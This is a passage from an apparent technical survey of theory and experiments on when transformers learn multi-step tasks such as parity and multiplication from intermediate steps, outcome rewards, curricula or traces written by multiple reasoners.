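### How two-bit steps help

If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of two bits is their product. When a sub-parity is $y = x_a x_b$, the product $y\,x_a x_b$ is $+1$ on every example. With a wrong pair of bits in place of $x_a$ and $x_b$, the product is $+1$ about as often as $-1$. Over 10,000 examples, the products sum to 10,000 for the right pair and typically to within a few hundred of zero for a wrong one.

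There are also few candidates. A 32-bit input has 496 pairs of bits. The final step multiplies two earlier sub-parities, and it has 1,035 possible pairs from the 32 input bits and 14 sub-parities. With 496 candidates, the variance bound allows a target-dependent signal of up to $G/22$, instead of $G/24{,}500$.

Kim and Suzuki proved that the signal is present for a simplified one-layer transformer, which an upper bound alone doesn't show. The network initially attends equally to all earlier positions. The gradient then contains sums of the kind just described, and those for the right pairs stand out. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits, up to constants, a single update makes the network attend to the right pair at every step.

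This requires teacher forcing. Otherwise, wrong sub-parities early in the trace corrupt all the later steps. Kim and Suzuki showed that a network can still learn without teacher forcing if it withholds later steps until the earlier ones produce useful values. It then learns one level of sub-parities per update, so a parity of 32 bits takes five updates.

Kim and Suzuki tested this on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret positions, using 100,000 examples. The network trained only on final answers stayed at chance. A network trained on the sub-parities without teacher forcing got some of them right but never predicted the answer. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or the method of withholding later steps solved the task. The networks only had to find the secret positions, because they were built with the operation that combines two bits into a parity.

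They also proved that learning without sub-parities is hard when the network trains on a finite sample, but this theorem is much weaker than the one for averages over all inputs. With a polynomial number of examples, it gives only a polynomial lower bound on the number of training steps. Their comparison uses more than $d^{11}$ examples. At 64 bits, $d^{11}$ is about $7 \times 10^{19}$, which is more than the number of possible inputs, so the theorem can't account for the failure in their experiment.

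*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of lower bound, based on the learner's memory. To use Gaussian elimination, a learner has to store many equations. The paper shows that a transformer with too little memory needs a number of examples exponential in $k$ to learn a parity of $k$ secret bits, if it passes over the data only a fixed number of times. The same transformer can represent the parity without writing any steps, so the difficulty lies in learning it. But the theorem applies only to networks with less than roughly $nk$ bits of memory, where $n$ is the input length. For 32 bits with 16 secret positions, the limit is about 512 bits, so the theorem does not cover the network in the experiment of Wies and colleagues, which had some 85 million weights.

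With steps, a number of examples nearly proportional to $n$ is enough. Each value in the trace of Wen and colleagues combines the previous value with one more secret bit of the input. Once the network takes the previous value into account, it only has to find which of the $n$ bits is correlated with the next value. In experiments on 100-bit inputs, a one-layer transformer trained with steps learned parities of 20 to 100 bits. Without steps, ten million examples were not enough to learn a parity of four bits.

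In these experiments, the network was trained on each example only once, but Wen and colleagues found that repetition can make up for missing steps. On 20-bit inputs with six secret positions, most of their networks learned the parity without steps from 10,000 examples in up to 1,000 passes through the data. With steps, five passes were enough. More data could even hurt, as one network learned from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. A small sample may help because different parities are slightly correlated in it by chance, which makes the gradient depend more on the target. A single failed training run on final answers therefore doesn't show that such training can't work.

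### Multi-digit multiplication

The variance bound for parities doesn't apply to multiplication, because there is only one multiplication function and so no secret to find. Yet networks trained on answers alone often fail to learn it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got fewer than 1% of answers completely right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

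The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training data at first included the written steps. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the questions and answers were left. Both networks had to answer the test questions without writing any steps. Two layers are therefore enough to compute the products, but training on answers alone did not produce the right weights.

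To find the cause, they looked at each digit of the answer separately. To compute $8331 \times 5015 = 41{,}779{,}965$, for example, long multiplication adds the products of digits in each column, starting from the right, and carries the tens into the next column.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 + 1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
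| 2 | 15 + 3 + 0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 40 + 3 + 0 + 5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 + 0 + 15 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 + 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The failing network quickly learned the digits in columns 0, 1 and 7, and later the one in column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6, which depend on many pairs of digits from different parts of the input. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had got stuck at a solution without these long-range dependencies. They could estimate the running totals much more accurately from the successful network's internal state than from the failing network's.

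Bai and colleagues then trained a new network to write only the answer, but also to predict each running total from its internal state. It reached 99% accuracy. The running totals are intermediate results of the multiplication, so the network still received part of the trace, though not as text to write out. Bai and colleagues nevertheless describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought.

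More recent experiments show that transformers can also learn multiplication without intermediate results. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to multiply five-digit numbers. A one-layer network scored 0% when trained on answers alone and 80.2% when trained with intermediate steps. A deeper network trained without steps scored 79.1%. That network reached 99.9% when it also wrote the answer from right to left, producing each digit after the ones that determine its carry.

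This is hard to reconcile with the 12-layer failure, since Bai and colleagues also put the digits in that order. They trained their network repeatedly on 80,800 examples, whereas Qiu and colleagues used up to 320,000. Other settings differed too, and neither paper isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

Even the spacing of the digits can affect how well a network learns to multiply from answers alone. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications without written steps. It got 78%, 80% and 89% right in three runs with spaces between the digits, but 1% in the only run without spaces. With written steps, it reached 100% within 13,000 training updates, compared with the 100,000 updates used to train on answers alone.

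A space may help by giving the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network's state at these positions encoded the carry. For one middle column, they replaced this state with the state from another multiplication that had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. The digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. The network had therefore learned to compute an intermediate result that was never in its training data.

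Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of individual binary digits are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters on numbers of up to six bits, and it then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in every test. But the training data showed the correct result of every step, and the grid already contained the products of the digits. The experiment is strong evidence that the steps are simple, but it doesn't show that a network could learn them from the answers alone.

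Written steps don't help if one of them is too hard. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer transformer learned to split a multiplication into simpler products and compute them correctly. It could also add two numbers almost perfectly, but it had to add as many as nine products in one step, without writing any partial sums, and its accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%.

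The gap can even appear within a single network. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on multiplication examples, some with the steps written out and some without. The transformers learned to produce both kinds of response. Their answers were correct when they wrote out the steps, but when they answered directly they were guessing, with about one chance in $10^{2n}$ of getting the product of two $n$-digit numbers right.

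## Can a learner find the steps for itself from final answers?

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards has made language models much better at multi-step problems. The model writes out an attempt, a program checks the final answer, and training makes attempts with correct answers more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 showed this can lead a model to write detailed reasoning, even if nobody grades the intermediate steps. The hardness theorems seem to rule this out, since they show that learning from final answers alone can be infeasible.

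### The information in an outcome reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers needs no data beyond input-output pairs. For each input $x$, the model writes a trace and an answer. The training algorithm compares the answer with $f(x)$, sets the reward to 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the weights. The model writes the traces itself, so they add no outside information about $f$. This kind of training is therefore a form of end-to-end learning, and the theorems about efficient end-to-end learners apply to it however much the model writes before it answers.

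With yes/no labels, the reward gives the same information as the label, because if the model answers 1 and gets no reward, the label must be 0. With more possible answers, the reward gives less information. For example, a wrong guess at a three-digit number rules out only that number.

Reinforcement learning from final answers can't learn a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can tell from a random function without the key. When outcome rewards do work, it must be because of what the model already knows, the structure of the task, or the choice of training problems.

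Choosing the problems can help a learner, because easy problems can provide intermediate supervision even if each one comes with only its final answer. Pseudorandom functions stay hard to learn even if the learner picks the inputs, but those inputs all have the same length. In the tree function of Goldreich and colleagues, the answer to a shorter input would be the value at an inner node, which is part of the trace for every longer input that begins the same way. A learner that could also ask about shorter inputs would soon know the whole function.

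### Steps the model has already seen

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies models that have only rarely seen the steps. The task is to compute the parity of a random bit string. A fraction $p$ of the training examples list the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the answer. Transformers trained on this mixture learned to write out the steps with probability about $p$, and these responses were correct. The rest of the time they guessed, so their overall accuracy was about $p + (1-p)/2$, or 62.5% for $p = 1/4$.

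These figures are for responses sampled at random. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, accuracy was about 50% when $p$ was below roughly 1/3 and close to 100% above it. A long response starts with the first input bit, since the parity of a single bit is the bit itself. A short response starts with the parity of the whole string, which the model can't predict and which equals the first input bit half the time. The first input bit is therefore the most probable first token. After writing it, the model continues with probability

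$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is more than 1/2 only if $p$ is more than 1/3. Otherwise the model stops there, and its answer is right half the time.

With 50-bit strings and $p = 1/4$, accuracy under greedy decoding was still at chance after 50,000 updates on 256 sequences each, or 12.8 million sequences in total. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction as many sequences, while the responses grew from one token to 50.

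It worked so fast because long responses always succeed and short ones succeed half the time. If the model generates attempts and trains only on the successful ones, the odds of a long response double each round. Starting from $p = 1/4$, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so $p$ rises to 0.4, which is past the threshold. Passing the threshold takes six rounds starting from 1%, and 19 starting from one in a million. But each round needs enough attempts to include some long responses. If their share shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, the time needed to find them grows exponentially.

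The paper proves a version of this for a series of linear predictors, which learn parity in polynomial time as long as the share of long examples isn't exponentially small. The reward in the theorem depends on the whole trace, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover rewards for the final answer alone. In the experiments, those rewards also worked with most of the training methods.

Here, reinforcement learning made the model use steps that its earlier training had already taught it. On five-digit multiplication, with traces in a quarter of the examples, greedy accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and traces in a tenth of the examples, none of three models learned the steps during the first stage, so reinforcement learning had no learned steps to strengthen.

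The same method also helped Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. Only 5% of its fine-tuning examples included the reasoning, but with reinforcement learning it soon matched a model fine-tuned on the reasoning for every problem. It then kept improving, and its responses became unlike the fine-tuning examples. The paper suggests that by then the model was drawing on its pretraining.

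### How much a correct step improves the chance of success

The doubling is an instance of Bayes' rule. If we keep only the successful attempts, the odds of any choice are multiplied by the chance of success with that choice, divided by the chance of success without it. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, call this number the task-advantage ratio. For an operation $j$ at step $s$, it is

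$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{\Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses } j \text{ at step } s]}{\Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses another operation at step } s]}.$$

Barzilai and Wolf's group study a simplified model that can already perform a set of operations and only has to learn which one to use at each step. They prove that, on average, training on successful attempts makes an operation more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

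Suppose the target is the parity of a secret subset of three bits. The model goes through the bits in order, and at each one it either includes the bit in a running parity or skips it. At first it chooses at random. If its first choice is correct, there is a 1/4 chance that the other two are correct as well, and then the answer is always right. Otherwise, the model has computed the parity of a wrong subset, which gives the right answer on half of all inputs. The chance of success is therefore

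$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{8}.$$

The chance of a correct final answer is 5/8 after a correct first choice, 1.25 times the 1/2 chance after a wrong one, which stays the same whatever the model does next. One round of training on successful attempts would raise the probability of the correct first choice from 50% to about 56%.

For $d$ bits the ratio is $1 + 1/2^{d-1}$. With 50 bits, it exceeds 1 by less than two parts in $10^{15}$. Detecting a difference that small would take about $10^{30}$ attempts, but there are only about $10^{15}$ subsets to try.

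A better starting model would get a much clearer signal. If it makes each of the other choices correctly with probability $q$, the ratio becomes $1 + q^{d-1}$. For 50 bits, that is 1.006 when $q$ is 0.9 and 1.61 when $q$ is 0.99. Outcome rewards can help a model that already identifies nearly all of the subset, but they give almost no guidance to one that starts with no information about it.

The ratio doesn't have to shrink as the trace gets longer. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of a correct answer by 0.8, because the model can often recover from a mistake. A correct step then has a ratio of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, the same as in the three-bit parity, whether the trace has three steps or a thousand. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model learns the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct operation's ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin and every wrong operation's ratio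 stays below 1. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, and it also grows as the correct operations become rarer in the starting model.

They argue that ordinary reasoning problems are more like this than like parity, since language models can often reach the right answer despite a few mistakes. This is plausible for many problems, but the theorem assumes the advantage and doesn't measure it in a real language model.

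Training can also go in the wrong direction on a very simple task. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits after it. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only after 1. Always writing 1, 1 succeeds every time, while always writing 2, 2 succeeds half the time.

Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability $p$. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Writing 1 first is $2p/(1-p)$ times as likely to succeed as writing 2 first. At $p = 1/4$ this ratio is 2/3, so training makes writing 1, the better choice, even rarer. With unlimited attempts per update, the success rate converges to 1/2 from any starting $p$ below 1/3, and to 1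 from any $p$ above it.

### Easy problems that reveal the steps of hard ones

Ran-Milo and colleagues study a task in which a wrong step early in a long trace has almost no effect on the average reward. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of $n$ points and gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the starting point's chain. It may write other points first, and the attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. Under a standard conjecture about circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer in a single step, but even a one-layer transformer can follow the links one by one.

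Suppose a model always moves forward but has a 10% chance of switching to the other chain at each step. After $k$ steps, it is on the right chain with probability $(1 + 0.8^k)/2$. The table shows how much the success rate would improve if training lowered the switching probability from 10% to 9%.

| Steps to the end | Success with 10% switching | Success with 9% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
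| 50 | 50.0007% | 50.0025% |

The improvement is easy to notice with three steps to go. Over 50 steps, though, the model will almost certainly switch several times, so its final position is very weak evidence of how well it chose each step.

The theorems show that if no training problem starts within some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost the same as at the start of training for a time exponential in $n$. But if a fixed share of the problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to move forward almost every time, in training time proportional to $n^2$. It then solves problems of every length, because each step uses the same rule and a short chain is enough to learn it.

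Both theorems apply to a one-layer linear transformer that already moves forward somewhat more often than backward. The positive theorem also excludes training problems of intermediate length, though the experiments succeeded when these were included.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each problem was a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. Problems were ranked by complexity, a measure of how much reasoning they need, and the hardest had complexity 15. After training only on the hardest problems, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of the same complexity. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15, and still solved 91.6% when the mix stopped at 10.

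A mixture is more varied as well as easier, so another comparison in the paper fixes the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Including easy problems still helped substantially. Training only on very easy problems did not work either, so the model needed some practice with longer ones.

A learner's current mistakes can also determine which problems it trains on next, much as boosting gives more weight to examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can exponentially reduce the number of worked solutions a teacher has to provide. In reinforcement learning, it makes the amount of computation needed depend less on how good the starting model is.

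In the sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner makes short problems out of pieces of long ones. The target is a machine that reads one input symbol at each step and updates its state by a fixed but unknown rule. Any stretch of a long computation is therefore itself a complete problem, with a starting state, some symbols and a final state.

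Suppose a model gets a ten-step stretch right half the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 100 stretches of a 1,000-step problem right with probability $2^{-100}$, so training on the long problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If a checker can confirm the state at the end of each stretch, the model needs only two attempts per stretch on average, or 200 in all. The learner in the paper uses this kind of decomposition to learn short stretches first and combine them into longer ones. The starting model needs only a reasonable chance of solving short problems, an exponentially weaker requirement than a reasonable chance of solving long ones.

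This is also consistent with the theorems about final answers, because the final state of a short problem is an intermediate state of a longer one, so the learner receives feedback about the trace. The same paper also considers a learner that can ask for the state at any step. The number of states it needs grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even though a complete trace contains $T$ states.

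### Hiding a growing part of the trace

If complete solutions are available, the trainer can make a long problem easy by showing the model how the solution begins. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaBack, which starts this way and gradually shows less. A model that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 1/2 completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If it sees the first 19 steps, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can practise the last two, and so on. This replaces one search of about a million attempts with 20 searches of a few attempts each.

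In practice, solutions don't divide neatly into steps, and some are harder than others. AdaBack therefore adjusts the revealed fraction separately for each problem. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and if their average reward reaches a threshold, AdaBack reveals less of the solution next time; otherwise, it reveals more.

Amani and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the model reads bits $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and writes pairs $(Y_i, Z_i)$. It can choose each $Y_i$ freely, but $Z_i$ must be the XOR of $X_i$, $Y_i$ and the previous $Z$, starting from 0. For example, if the input is 101 and the model chooses 0, 1, 1 as the $Y$ bits, the correct $Z$ bits are 1, 0, 0. On a 16-bit input, random guessing gets every $Z$ bit right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

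The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and 1,024 training examples. Supervised training on the complete solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning reached a reward of 0.1, the reward for an answer in the right format. AdaBack learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. An earlier method called R3, which mixes solutions cut off at various points instead of going from easy to hard, reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

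AdaBack also lets the model test alternatives that the fixed solutions don't contain. With all but the last pair visible, it can try both values of the last $Y$ and find that the correct $Z$ changes with it. This identifies one of the three bits that determine $Z$, so the model only has to find the other two. Amani and colleagues argue that this reduces the number of examples needed from the order of $L^2$ to about $L$ for inputs of $L$ bits, though they describe the argument as simplified.

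The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3 models with one or three billion parameters. DeepScaleR is a harder set of problems, and the "paired" problems each join two GSM8K problems.

| Training method | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Paired GSM8K, 3B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9 | 63.7 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
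| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 72.7 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| AdaBack only | 39.2 | 73.3 | 49.2 | 10.6 |
| Supervised training, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 42.2 | 12.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone, in the first row, never uses the written solutions, so comparing AdaBack with it is unfair. AdaBack alone scores 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the method in the second row, which does use them. AdaBack made no difference for some models that quickly reached nearly perfect scores on the training problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their pretraining data probably included many similar problems, so they rarely fail to find a correct solution without help.

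### Rewarding steps or whole attempts

Rewarding each step makes learning easy, even for parity. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied functions built from two-bit operations, including the parity, AND and OR of a secret subset of bits. Their one-layer transformer has the two-bit operation built in and has to learn which earlier values to combine. With a reward for every step, it learns the whole trace in a single update.

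This works because the reward compares each step with the result that correctly follows from what the model wrote in the previous steps. If the model gets an early step wrong but combines the right values afterwards, it still earns the later rewards, so it can learn all the steps at once. Supervised training without teacher forcing instead compares every step with the original correct trace, so the model learns one level of the trace per update, as in Kim and Suzuki's method, but without withholding the later steps.

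Lyu and colleagues prove that when a model is rewarded only for its final answer, the gradient contains almost no information about the secret subset. This is true even if the model writes a trace before it answers. Their bound is essentially the same as the one Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for training on labels.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, nevertheless proved that a learner given only the total score for each attempt (outcome supervision) needs no more data than one given a score for each step (process supervision), up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of attempts and sees every state and action in them.

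The individual scores can often be worked out from the totals. If an attempt with steps $a$ and $b$ scores 1, one with $b$ and $c$ scores 1, and one with $a$ and $c$ scores 2, then $a$ and $c$ are worth 1 each and $b$ is worth nothing. In general, the learner picks the scoring rule, from a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, whose totals best fit the data. With $n$ attempts of $T$ steps each, this rule estimates the expected total score of any way of choosing steps (a policy) with an error of at most the order of

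$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the one that produced the data to be in a given state and take a given action there. The learner can use the estimated scores in place of the missing ones and then apply any method designed for process supervision.

The theorem is about the number of attempts, not the time needed to find the best-fitting rule. Pseudorandom functions are infeasible to learn because finding that rule takes too long. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. The hardness results are compatible with this, but they imply that for some tasks no efficient algorithm can overcome those limitations.

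The data also have to cover the states that a good policy would reach. When a language model writes a trace, the state is the whole text so far, so two attempts never return to a common state once they differ. The data therefore cover the last state of a correct trace only if the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing the entire trace. If that model gets each of 50 steps right with probability 1/2, $C$ is $2^{50}$ for the policy that always gets them right, so the guarantee is useless.

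It is also essential that the total is the sum of the scores for each step. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, one of them correct, and the state records only the number of steps taken. Random attempts choose the correct action half the time at every step, so $C$ is only 2. If the total is the number of correct actions, a learner can find which actions raise it from a modest number of attempts. If the total is 1 when all 20 actions are correct and 0 otherwise, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million times, and the failures don't show which actions were wrong.

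Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that learning from such all-or-nothing scores can require on the order of $2^T$ attempts, whatever method the learner uses. When the total score is the sum of the scores for each step, they found that a learner that sees only the total needs more attempts by a factor of $T$, and that no method can avoid this increase.

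Even with two steps, a learner that sees only the total score can need exponentially more attempts than one that sees a score for each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which the learner makes its own attempts and the step scores depend on $d$ unknown numbers. A number of attempts proportional to about $d^2$ is enough for a given accuracy when the learner sees each step's score, but every learner that sees only the total needs exponentially many in $d$, even though it knows in advance how each action changes the state.

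## What if the steps shown are partial or come from different reasoners?

The guarantees for learning from traces assume that every trace is complete and that one reasoner wrote them all. Collections of worked solutions seldom meet both conditions. MathInstruct, a training set of mathematical problems, combines 13 smaller sets, and a problem's solution may be a written derivation or a computer program, depending on which set it came from.

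In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi and colleagues study reasoners that compute the same function by different steps. The steps are all correct, and learning from any one reasoner is easy, but learning can become infeasible when the training data include examples from several reasoners.

### Sources that cover different inputs

Suppose each trace is labeled with its source, and an unknown rule determines which source covers which inputs. The learner can group the traces by source and fit one predictor to each group. Each predictor works on the inputs its source covered. The source would be right on the other inputs too, but the predictor is untested there. To answer a new input, the learner has to know which source would have covered it.

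If an efficient algorithm can predict this, the learner can pick the right rule nearly every time. If not, even weak learning can be infeasible with only two sources. Joshi and colleagues proved this for repeated linear thresholds, which are easy to learn from a single source's traces. The proof assumes either that local pseudorandom generators exist or that lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer.

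When two sources compute the same function differently, examples from one can leave out the steps used by the other. For example, a function might output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Source A checks whether the input is 10 and whether it is 01, then joins the results with OR. Source B checks whether the input contains a 1 and whether it contains a 0, then joins the results with AND.

| Input | A's checks | B's checks | Answer |
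|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Now suppose A covers the inputs whose answer is 0, and B covers those whose answer is 1. Every trace in the data is then either 0, 0 or 1, 1. A's checks would be informative on 01 and 10, which B covers, and B's would be informative on 00 and 11, which A covers. Anyone who knows the answer to an input can write down its trace and source without knowing how to compute the function.

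The same arrangement works for functions that are hard to learn from input-output pairs, as long as they have a short formula of each kind. Local pseudorandom generators provide such functions. Given an efficient learner for two sources, one could add the uninformative steps to each input-output pair and run the learner on the result. If it succeeded, the function would be efficiently learnable from the pairs alone, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard to learn. The trace must also reveal nothing else when a repeated threshold carries out these formulas, so Joshi and colleagues built a simulation whose trace contains only the results of the checks, a run of zeros and the answer.

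### One candidate from each source

The learner can still use the sorted piles by running all the fitted rules on a new input and listing one complete trace from each. With enough data, the list almost always contains the trace that the right source would have written, and the procedure is efficient. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a gap between coverage (having a correct trace on the list) and accuracy (giving the correct answer).

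This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the learner never has to choose a trace from the list. In the example with A and B, the list for every input could be "0, 0, so the answer is 0" and "1, 1, so the answer is 1". One of them is always right, but the list doesn't show which one. The guarantee has to be about whole traces, because a list of both possible answers to a yes/no question always includes the correct one.

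Such a list is useful when there is a separate way to check solutions, for instance by running a program or verifying a proof. Joshi and colleagues also suggest using it as a starting point for reinforcement learning, but outcome rewards would not help with the hard functions in their proof.

### Traces mixed without labels

Suppose instead that each input goes to a randomly chosen source, so every source covers the full range of inputs. If each trace is labeled with its source, the problem disappears because the learner can keep one source's traces and discard the rest. The amount of data it needs then grows only in proportion to the number of sources. But if the traces are unlabeled, learning can again be infeasible.

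The proof uses a function that runs a series of checks. Exactly one check succeeds when the answer is 1, and none succeed when it is 0. All the sources run the checks in the same cyclic order, but each starts at a different point. With four checks and four sources, any input whose answer is 1 produces 0010, 0100, 1000 or 0001 with equal probability, whichever check it passes. The trace is then a 1 in a random position, which the learner could generate from the answer alone. With a single source, each check's result would always appear in the same position, and the learner could work out each check separately.

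Even seeing all four traces for every input would not help if they came in no particular order, because the same four strings would appear each time. So no efficient method can sort such traces by source. A small set of traces is enough to learn the function if they are sorted by source, but unsorted traces don't help, however many there are. The theorem applies only when the number of sources grows with the size of the problem, though it can grow very slowly. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that it also holds with only two.

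Learning can still be efficient when traces from different reasoners are mixed. Suppose each trace gives the running parity of $k$ secret bits, but different traces take the bits in different orders. Joshi and colleagues proved that an efficient learner can find the secret bits even if an adversary picks the order for each trace after seeing all the inputs, and even if random errors affect the steps. Without errors, the order matters little because the running parity changes once for every secret bit that is 1, so the number of changes is the same in every order. Their algorithm needs about $k$ times as many traces as it would with one fixed order. Transformers trained on error-free traces showed a similar pattern, with the data and training time they needed growing roughly in proportion to $k$.

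### Asking for traces in small batches

A learner can avoid both problems if it can choose which examples get traces. In Joshi and colleagues' algorithm, the learner starts with a large set of input-output pairs and requests traces for them in small batches. One source must supply all the traces in a batch, but an adversary may pick a different source for each batch after seeing it. The arrangement with A and B no longer works, because neither source can skip the inputs on which its steps are informative.

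The algorithm is a form of boosting. It draws a random batch, fits a rule to the traces, and tests the rule on all the input-output pairs. If the pairs the rule gets wrong carry more than a quarter of the total weight, the algorithm draws another batch. Otherwise it keeps the rule for the final vote and reweights the pairs. For example, if the wrong pairs carry exactly a quarter of the weight, their weight triples relative to the others, so they make up half the total.

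With $m$ input-output pairs, the algorithm needs at most $8\ln(2m)$ rules, rounded up, which is 117 for a million pairs and 172 for a billion. The size of each batch of traces is proportional to the VC dimension of the input-to-answer functions and does not depend on the accuracy $\varepsilon$, so higher accuracy requires more pairs and a few more rounds, but no more traces from any one source. In contrast, a learner that fits one rule to one source's traces generally needs a number of traces proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

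Rajaraman and colleagues had used boosting in a similar way to reduce the number of traces needed from a single teacher. With several sources, it is not yet known whether a learner could manage with this few traces from each without adapting its requests to earlier results.

### How many steps can be missing?

Wies and colleagues proved that a network can learn the parity of a secret half of the input bits, using a trace in which the number of sub-parities grows in proportion to the input length. They left open whether a fixed number of sub-tasks could give a similar advantage.

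For statistical-query learners, a fixed number of sub-parities is not enough. Three sub-parities let the learner find the secret bits in four groups. If 16 of 32 bits are secret, each group has four secret bits, and there are only 35,960 ways to choose four bits out of 32. But if 128 of 256 bits are secret, each group has 32, and there are about $6 \times 10^{40}$ ways to choose them.

A different hint could be enough on its own, such as whether at least half of the 16 secret bits are 1 in each 32-bit example. A secret bit matches this hint on about 60% of random inputs, and any other bit matches it on 50%. A few thousand examples would therefore be enough to identify all the secret bits and compute their parity. As with the nodes of the pseudorandom tree, how many results a trace must contain depends on how much each one reveals about the hidden rule. These calculations don't show whether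 gradient descent would use such a hint.

Leaving out some steps makes each remaining one harder to learn. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* tests this on parity by adding training examples that omit every other step. Each value in these partial traces depends on the previous value shown and two input bits instead of one, which is still far easier to learn than computing the whole parity at once. Without partial traces, the model learned to write out the steps reliably only when full traces made up at least a third of its examples. Adding partial traces lowered that threshold.

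Joshi and colleagues mention as an open problem another case, where each step may be erased at random. The effect depends on how many earlier values a step uses. Suppose half of all steps are missing, and each step uses only the previous one and the input. Then a quarter of the traces show any given step together with the one before it, so the learner needs about four times as much data. If a step instead uses 100 earlier values, the chance of seeing them all along with the result is $2^{-101}$, so the learner would have to learn from examples where some of these values are missing.

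Sometimes the learner can choose which steps to see. Rajaraman and colleagues let a learner ask for the state at any step, and note that for many machines a single state takes less work to produce than a complete trace. Joshi and colleagues suggest studying learners that can ask for just the beginning of a solution, similar to what the AdaBack method of Amani and colleagues provides. Nobody has yet determined which classes can be learned efficiently this way.

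### Hidden steps between two observations

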